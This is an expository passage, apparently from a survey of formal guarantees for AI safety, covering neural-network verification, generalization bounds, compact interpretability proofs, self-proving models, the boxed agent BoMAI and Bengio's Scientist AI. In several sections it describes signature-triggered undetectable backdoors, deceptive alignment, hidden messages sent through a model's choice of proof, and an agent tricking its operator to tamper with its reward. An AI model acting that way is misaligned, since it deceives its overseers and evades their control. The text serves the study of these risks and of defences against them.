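Nayebi's abstract describes heads learned to a mean-squared error of ε, which engineers can estimate from test data, but the theorem assumes a bound on the largest error over all possible histories. A truthfulness head that scores a lie as the truth on one history in a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.000004, but its largest error is 2, and an agent that maximises the learned total has an incentive to find that history. Good average accuracy on test data would therefore not satisfy the theorem, although Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation.

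## What can be proved about a trained network

Many of the theorems discussed so far depend on the accuracy of a learned component. For example, Nayebi's theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories, and the theorem about the mail sorter requires good estimates of how often each network reads a zip code correctly. Researchers have three main ways to prove something about a trained network. They can check its output for every input in some region, use a sample to bound its average error, or work out how it computes its answers and base a proof on that.

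### Checking every input in a region

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed formula, usually a very long one. In many networks, each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number z, then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Consider a flood forecaster with one input and two hidden units. The input x is the gauge reading in centimetres above the seasonal average, and the forecast is

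p = 0.12 + 0.08·h₁ − 0.06·h₂, where h₁ = max(0, 1 + x) and h₂ = max(0, x).

Tonight the gauge reads 0, but it could be off by up to a centimetre either way. The controller releases the water when p exceeds 0.1, and we want to prove that it would do so for every x from −1 to 1. Testing −1, 0 and 1 gives forecasts of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.22 but leaves infinitely many values untested.

The simplest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x is between −1 and 1, then h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The forecast is therefore at least 0.12 + 0 − 0.06 = 0.06. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because the method combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different inputs (x = −1 and x = 1).

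Branching on the sign of x helps. If x is at most 0, then h₂ is 0 and the forecast is at least 0.12. If x is at least 0, then h₁ is at least 1 and the forecast is at least 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.14. The forecast is above 0.1 in both cases, so the controller always releases the water. We don't need to branch on h₁, because 1 + x is never negative in this region.

A better bound can make branching unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, h₂ is never above the line (1 + x)/2. Substituting this line for h₂ shows that the forecast is at least 0.12 + 0.05·(1 + x), which is never below 0.12. This method accounts for how each unit depends on x, so it doesn't combine values that can't occur together.

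In a larger network, the straight-line bounds are often too loose, so the verifier has to branch into separate cases. Each unit that could be either positive or zero may double the number of cases, and 300 such units could produce 2^300, or about 10^90.

### Reluplex and the cost of certainty

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified neural networks with 300 ReLU units each. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had considered replacing the system's lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 of these networks. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, which score the possible advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "turn strongly left".

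Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations, and branches on a unit only after correcting it five times. Branching on about 10% of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 of the 45 networks, they also proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours, and the attempts on the other four networks timed out. Another query found an input for which a network's output differed from the lookup table's, a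 discrepancy that simulations had also suggested.

Such proofs can be slow because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues show. A method that was fast for every network would therefore give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of them is deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (…)". If each input is either 1 for true or 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the first bracket is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit for each bracket, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true, so proving that the sum never reaches 0 means proving that the formula has no solution. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, though, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

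### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branching with straight-line bounds like the one above. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Participants vote on which sets of questions go into the main track, so we should not expect the same success rate for networks in general.

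The networks range in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and some of the verification problems for it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images uses networks with only about 70,000 parameters. The designers cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification feasible, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

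Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of a set of small images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, or about 3%, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

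Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up had no recorded errors, even though its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the running program when an output is very close to the limit.

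### What a specification can say

The competition's questions show what kinds of properties people can write down:

| Network | Property |
|---|---|
| Image classifier | The label stays the same if pixels change slightly |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | If the sensor readings are in given ranges, so is the estimate |
| Database index | The prediction error stays below a limit |
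| Power-grid planner | The planned power flows come close to satisfying the physical constraints |
| Drone controller | The drone returns to a stable state |
| Sentence classifier | Every point in a given box gets the label "positive" |

A verifier can check that the forecast changes by less than 0.05 if the gauge is wrong by a centimetre, because this property depends only on the network. But a forecaster that outputs 0.05 every evening also has this property, and a controller that relied on that forecaster would never release any water. Verifying that the forecast is right requires a mathematical description of the river, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

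Engineers have good descriptions of some systems, such as the equations for electricity in a grid, which the benchmark's designers could build into the power-grid question. The drone's physics was harder for verifiers to handle, so the designers trained a second network to imitate it. A proof about the drone's controller therefore applies to this learned model of the drone, not to the drone itself.

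The sentence classifier shows how much a specification can leave out. It is meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers took a sentence, produced variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these points and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces its inputs. If someone asks the question in a way the designers didn't think of, the resulting point may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

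This is a serious problem for Nayebi's theorem. A verifier could in principle prove that a learned head is always within 0.0002 of a reference function, but someone would have to write that function down. For the truthfulness head, the function would have to determine, for every possible message, whether it is true.

### Limits on the average error

Statistical guarantees avoid this problem because the network learns what is right from examples. These guarantees are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because they hold with high probability and allow some error.

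Let R̂(h) be the average loss of a trained network h on m training examples, and let R(h) be its average loss on new examples from the same distribution. Suppose the losses of all the networks lie within an interval of width Δ. Before looking at the data, we choose a prior P that gives each possible network a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from a standard result that holds for independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

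R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The proof starts with a single network chosen in advance, for which the probability that R exceeds R̂ by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²). Training could produce any of the possible networks, so we need a bound that holds for all of them at once. We allow the bound to fail for each network h with probability at most δ·P(h), which adds up to at most δ over all networks, and solve for t.

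If we can write a network as a program of n bits, we can give it a weight of 2^(−n), so simple networks get better guarantees. Suppose the forecaster has 2,500 parameters of 4 bits each, or 10,000 bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 6,931, and it is wrong on 5% of the evenings in its training data. If δ is 0.01 and the data cover ten years, or about 3,650 evenings, the last term is 0.97. The theorem then guarantees only that the forecaster is wrong at most 102% of the time, which researchers call a vacuous bound.

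With a million evenings, the last term would be 0.059, and the bound would be a useful 10.9%. But collecting a million evenings of records from one river would take over 2,700 years. The designers could combine records from many rivers, but the theorem would then be about an evening drawn at random from all of them, and the forecaster could still be bad at predicting this river.

A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. If the designers keep 1,000 evenings out of training, the forecaster is fixed independently of those evenings, so ln(1/P(h)) disappears and the last term is only 0.048. A test set is therefore usually better for certifying one finished network, while bounds based on training data are more useful for explaining why training works at all.

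PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a network that we draw at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. For losses between 0 and 1, a common version is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ),

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on one network, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), and the bound is almost the same as before. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound of this type in 2017, for a small randomised network that recognises handwritten digits.

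### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more parameters, and their training tokens (words or parts of words) are not independent, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this dependence by counting whole documents as examples. But modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so they had to be compressed by a factor of more than 100, which ruined their performance.

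*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats individual tokens as data points, using theorems that allow each token to depend on earlier ones. It gives non-vacuous generalization bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. But the bounds apply to a heavily compressed version of the model, with about 2 bits per parameter, and may not hold for the original.

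Finzi and colleagues improved the token-based approach and worked through a typical case. A model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the next token, so random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11. A model with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter might have a training loss of about 2, and the bound adds about 1.8. This means the model gives the right token a typical probability of 13.5% in training, and the theorem guarantees about 2.2%, compared with 0.002% for random guessing.

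However, the guarantee limits the average loss only if we redraw each next token while keeping the preceding text from the training data, so it does not cover new prompts. A low loss also means only that the model predicts text well, including the false statements people write.

A "non-vacuous" bound can also be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, at 14.84 bits, while random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits. With a smaller sample, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) considers an easier problem, in which developers train only a small classifier on top of a language model. It finds that the bound tightens when they limit the size of each training update more strictly.

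### When the distribution changes

All these bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the forecaster is wrong on every evening when snow is melting and right on all others. If snow was melting on 1% of the training evenings, its error rate is 1%, and a large enough sample would give an upper bound close to 1%. If snow melts on 40% of evenings after a snowy winter, the forecaster is wrong 40% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only bounds the error rate on the old distribution.

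We can adjust the theorem if we know how much the distribution has changed. If no type of evening has become more than k times as common, the error rate is at most k times as high. In this case k is 40, which gives a bound of exactly 40%. But the designers seldom know k in advance, and no finite k exists for a situation that never occurred in training. An agent can also cause a shift itself, because its actions affect what it sees next.

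Even without a distribution shift, a low average error rate doesn't rule out disastrous errors. A network that is wrong on 0.1% of evenings could be wrong on just those before the largest floods.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Tools like α,β-CROWN treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm those weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding that algorithm can shorten a proof about the network.

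One study trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The models get 99.92% of them right on average.

The models all work in roughly the same way. An attention mechanism gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the model mostly copies the number with the greatest weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 21 and 20, the 21 gets about 77% of their combined weight, which is usually enough for the model to output 21.

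Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a model's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, the number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
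|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also take worst cases of separate parts | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part, with a crude limit on the error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The program therefore doesn't need to check the mixtures.

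The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because they bound parts of the network separately. For example, suppose two parts contribute 0 and 10 for one input and 10 and 0 for another. The total is 10 for both inputs, but a proof that uses the worst case of each part can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues raise the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% by first moving the average of one part into the other.

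A more accurate explanation also gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. According to the explanation, a number's attention weight depends almost entirely on its size. The proved accuracy tended to be higher where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a general test for explanations of networks.

Errors without a known pattern are the main obstacle. No explanation of a network is perfect, and a proof has to assume that the remaining errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, each error was small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and therefore useless.

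These proofs also required people to study the model and write the strategies by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this step in principle. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the description's error in one layer is at most ε, its error in the next is at most K·ε plus a new error, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference.

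This limit can grow quickly. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is about 2,657. The crosscoder paper obtains useful bounds for some individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same unit. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 80% but made the description about 20% less accurate. The penalty may help future proofs, but the errors are still far too large.

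Compact proofs need a specification as well. The task "output the largest number" has a precise definition, and every input was equally likely by design, but nobody can define a good answer to a medical question so precisely. A proof of 95.3% accuracy also does not establish what the model does on the other 4.7% of inputs.

### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes argue that all such efforts are hopeless because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs 7". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Nayebi's halting argument in the previous section is of the same kind.

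The theorem applies to a checker that must work for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program. For example, a program that always outputs 3 clearly never outputs 7. Engineers choose what to build, so they can reject any design whose safety they cannot prove.

A single pass through a fixed network is also easier than the general case. It always finishes, and a computer can represent only a finite number of inputs of a given size, so any precisely stated question about the output is decidable by trying them all. Gross and colleagues did this for 17 million inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699 possibilities, which is far too many to try in practice.

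Undecidability matters when a scaffold runs a network repeatedly with unlimited time and memory, because such a system could simulate any program. Designers could still limit the number of steps or require a design that comes with a proof.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptography gives a more practical reason for pessimism. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get the output it wants by slightly changing almost any input.

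For example, the forecaster could check whether the last digits of its readings form a valid digital signature, and output a flood probability of 0.01 if they do. No one could produce a valid signature in a reasonable time without the key, so the customer could test the forecaster on billions of evenings without finding a fault. Someone who reads the parameters might notice the code for the signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some types of network, a backdoor can be hidden even from a full inspection. This result depends on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

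The result also limits verification. A fast verifier that never certifies a network with such a backdoor must also refuse to certify nearly all the honest networks of the same type, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to identify the networks with backdoors. A reliable verifier is still possible, but it would be of little use for these networks.

The argument assumes that the customer receives only the finished network from someone who wants to deceive them. A developer who controls the data, the code and the random numbers used in training has other evidence that no one planted a backdoor.

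### Objectives that arise in training

Training may also produce unwanted behaviour that nobody planted. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider networks that have learned to search for actions that do well on an objective of their own. They call this the mesa-objective, as distinct from the base objective that the developers use in training.

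Suppose developers train a network to operate the reservoir's gate so that the town stays dry. Training could produce a network that searches for actions that keep the town dry, or one that searches for actions that keep a downstream gauge low. If a low gauge always meant a dry town in training, both networks would do equally well, so training would not favour either. They would behave differently only when a low gauge no longer meant a dry town, for example if debris blocked the gauge.

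Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A network with a different objective might represent that it is in training and act as the developers want so that they don't change its objective. It would act differently once it detected that training was over. In 2019, this was a theoretical argument, not an experimental result.

Such objectives affect the three kinds of proof differently. A verifier's proof that the gate opens for every input in some region holds whatever the network's objective is. A statistical bound also still holds for new examples from the training distribution. But the bound cannot distinguish between the two networks, which have the same training loss, and it guarantees nothing after the distribution shifts. If the network can detect that training is over, its inputs have by definition changed.

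A proof about a network's internal workings could in principle rule out a bad objective, but it would need a formal definition of what it means for a network to have an objective. That definition has to refer to how the network computes its actions, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, and no such definition is accepted yet. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper instead relies on assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are.

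### Models that prove each answer

If we can't verify a network, we may still be able to verify its answers. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to convince a fixed checking program, called the verifier, that each answer is right. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. As *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) explains, an interactive proof must have two properties:

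- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier, whatever it does.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and a proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 6, so it can't be larger than 6. If the model answered 3 instead, a proof would require integers a and b such that 84a + 30b = 3. None exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 6.

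Soundness depends only on the verifier, which is short enough for people to check, so it holds for every question and every model, including one with a backdoor or an unwanted objective. How often the model succeeds depends on its training. A good average success rate doesn't guarantee a proof on any particular question, so a system that uses such a model needs a safe fallback for when a proof fails.

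The hard part is writing the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies how to train the verifier as well. A learned verifier could cover more kinds of questions, but someone would have to show that it cannot be fooled. People could also act as verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, while people make mistakes.

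Many important answers have no proof of this kind. A flood probability of 0.2 for tonight doesn't follow from any axioms, so the forecaster cannot prove it to a verifier. It could prove that it calculated 0.2 correctly from a given prior and dataset, but not that the prior and data describe the river well.

The model can also choose among different valid proofs of the same answer. For 84 and 30, the numbers 4 and −11 work as well as −1 and 3, because 84 × 4 − 30 × 11 is also 6. The verifier accepts both, so a model with a backdoor could send a hidden message through its choice of proof even if every answer it gave was correct.

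## Building the oracle first

Once designers have chosen a prior and a dataset, they can define the right answer to "Will it flood tonight?" as the posterior probability, although no forecaster can prove that its own answer is right. The right position for the gate also depends on how much people mind floods and wasted water, and nobody knows how to specify such preferences reliably. Some researchers therefore want to start with an oracle, which only answers questions, and deal with decisions separately.

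The theorems about AIXI give another reason to prefer prediction over action, because a bad choice of universal machine does much less damage to a predictor than to an agent. But defining the right answer does not make it easy to compute, and somebody still has to choose the prior.

A prediction need not involve a preference. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare an ideal predictor to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way whoever is sleeping under the tree. They add that a classifier acquires a preference if its developers give one class double weight in training. Suppose floods follow 10% of evenings, and a forecaster learns to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its best constant forecast is 0.10. If the developers count every flood twice because floods matter more, the best forecast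 rises to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. This is no longer the probability of a flood, because it also reflects a judgement about how bad floods are.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how people might control and use an oracle. Bengio and colleagues describe such work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Containment is difficult because an oracle with its own goals could choose its answers to influence the people who read them.

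Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that should have no reason to seek power over the outside world. The agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. Those rewards are fixed by the time the operator leaves the room, so power over the outside world could not increase them.

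Like AIXI, BoMAI is a Bayesian agent, but it plans using only its most probable world model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the mentor taking over falls to zero and that BoMAI's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could learn the wrong explanation. In one world model, the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI learned the second model, it might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that would alter the cell.

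Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such models with a penalty on memory. Each world model is a program that can use only ℓ cells of memory to compute what happens during an episode, but has unlimited memory between episodes. The prior multiplies the program's weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, similar to the way AIXI penalizes program length. A model in which the outside world affects the reward during an episode has to track that world, which should take extra memory.

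They call a world model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. Their safety theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1. It has three main premises:

- The true environment and the mentor's policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
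- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model.

The proof compares the true model with all the models that need more memory. If β is small enough, the prior gives the true model 100 times as much weight as all those models combined. To outweigh this, the evidence would have to favour them by a factor of 100, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 1%. So with at least 99% probability, BoMAI never uses a model that needs more memory than the true one. Its models also become accurate in the long run. By the third premise, an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one must be benign.

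The third premise is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues have only indirect evidence for it. Among programs that scored above the median on a public set of reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before its guarantee holds, and BoMAI could use a harmful model until then. Reducing β strengthens the guarantee but lowers the true model's weight relative to false models that need less memory, which can slow learning. No real computer could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

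BoMAI's answers can be false even if its model is benign. It gets its reward by convincing the operator, so a persuasive wrong answer can be rewarded as highly as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, since people can keep adjusting the procedure until it works. That is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a flawed plan for the dam and the town follows it.

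### Separating facts from claims

Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that never acquires goals, instead of confining an agent that has them. The predictor is part of the Scientist AI, which Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing. The predictor takes a context x and a statement y, and returns a probability Q(y | x) that y is true.

Ordinary language models learn by predicting what people write, and people often write to persuade others or get something done. A model that imitates such text may also imitate the writers' goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training models on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to reproduce it.

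The design deals with this through contextualization, which turns the training data into two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with details such as the date. For example, "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true even though Ptolemy was wrong. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act. If someone filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn about the people making these claims without having to accept them.

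But a predictor could become good at predicting what people say without estimating whether it is true. The design therefore includes an Explainer, a second learned component that generates unobserved statements that might explain a record. When the record is "A wrote X", these statements must include X. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they help explain the data.

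For example, suppose the levee leaks on 10% of winter days, and a newspaper reports a leak on 80% of the days when there is one and on 5% of the others. Given the record "the newspaper reported a leak", the probability of a leak is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If a second, equally reliable newspaper checks independently and also reports a leak, the probability rises to about 97%. But if a thousand websites copy the first newspaper, the probability stays at 64%, even though the claim appears a thousand times in the data.

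The Explainer can also help answer questions after training. Suppose the levee leaks with probability 0.64, and the probability of a flood is 0.5 if it leaks and 0.05 if it doesn't. The system can weight each case by its probability to get the overall probability of a flood, 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.05, or about 0.34. It can then show people the statements it used.

Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it. A program would have to identify which statements in an enormous collection of documents are measurements. If it labels an invented gauge reading as a measurement, even a perfect posterior will treat that reading as a fact.

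### The posterior as the training target

Once the data are ready, training has to bring the predictor Q close to the posterior P_n. The design requires an error measure J that is zero if Q equals P_n on every query and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on the effects of giving them, but an honest answer can still be wrong.

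Their main result about accuracy is a proof that the proportion of queries with certain overconfident errors approaches zero as training continues. One such error is to output a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. In the reservoir example, this would make the rule hold the water when the posterior calls for releasing it.

But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use. Every error of this kind is larger than 0.05, so convergence eliminates them almost by definition. The proof does not show that a real network would converge, and the theorem still allows bad answers to rare queries. The paper also assumes realizability, on the grounds that language, mathematics and computer code can express any known scientific theory.

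### Training that ignores consequences

A network might also pick up goals during training, before it gets close to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by making training consequence-invariant, which means that no part of the process may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of using its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning based on real-world results. It also rules out saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best after release. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

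The predictor can still learn to predict the consequences of actions, including releasing its own answers. The restriction is on why training favours one predictor over another.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Some shuffles of the possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, leave the past and every prior probability unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its output stays the same when we apply any such shuffle to both x and y. The posterior has this property because the shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data.

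Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk. A counter starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right, and if the probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, the counter moves right with that probability. Any forecast in this range is therefore accurate. A predictor could steer the counter to 10 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the counter is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above 10, and nobody could detect this by checking the accuracy of the forecasts.

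Under a swap of left and right throughout the future, consequence-invariance requires the probability of a step right from position z to equal the probability of a step left from −z. If the forecast probability of a step right is 0.75 at position 5, it must be 0.25 at −5. Steering to 10 requires 0.75 at both positions, so an invariant predictor can't do it.

As Bengio and colleagues note, an invariant predictor can still steer the counter towards 0 from both sides. It can also push the counter towards 10 from positive positions and towards −10 from negative ones, so that it settles near either with equal probability. The protection therefore depends on a symmetry that exchanges the harmful outcome with a different one, and many real harms, such as the flooding of a town, may have no such counterpart.

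The design also requires invariance only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors. If the random starting networks are equally likely to lean left or right, training is equally likely to produce a predictor that steers to 10 or one that steers to −10. This symmetry doesn't make either predictor unlikely, so Bengio and colleagues need a further argument to show that they are.

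### A bound on dangerous predictors

The further argument begins with a harmful event H that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the risk of H too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still increases the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A limit of 0.69 allows the odds to double, which would raise a 1% risk to just under 2%.

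The posterior assigns these risks, and they may differ from the real ones. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign a low risk of harm to advice to use it. A predictor that gives this advice would then count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

We then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training error J. The theorem uses two quantities:

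- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are random, as they are before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make this fraction in any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The proof starts with a single band. Before training, the dangerous fraction in the band is at most R_shell, and training increases it by a factor of at most C_bad, so during training it is at most C_bad · R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely the predictor is to be in each band, so the same bound applies. Suppose one predictor in a million is dangerous in one band and three in a million in another, and training increases these fractions at most 20-fold. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most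 60 in a million, whichever band it ends up in.

Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem is algebraic once we assume that C_bad exists, and that neither factor is directly computable in practice. The assumption is very weak. A fraction of one in a million can't grow more than a million-fold, so a finite C_bad exists whenever there are finitely many bands and training never produces predictors that were impossible at the start. The theorem is useful only if the product of the two factors is small, and the argument that it is small is informal.

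R_shell is hard to measure because it includes the low-error bands where well-trained predictors end up. A network with random parameters almost never has such low error, so we can't estimate the dangerous fraction in these bands by generating random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

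The paper also has a simpler result that requires neither factor. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit. But developers have to stop training at some point, and this result does not rule out a dangerous predictor when they do.

### Ten thousand errors or one shared cause

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In one example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10000, or 10^-20000.

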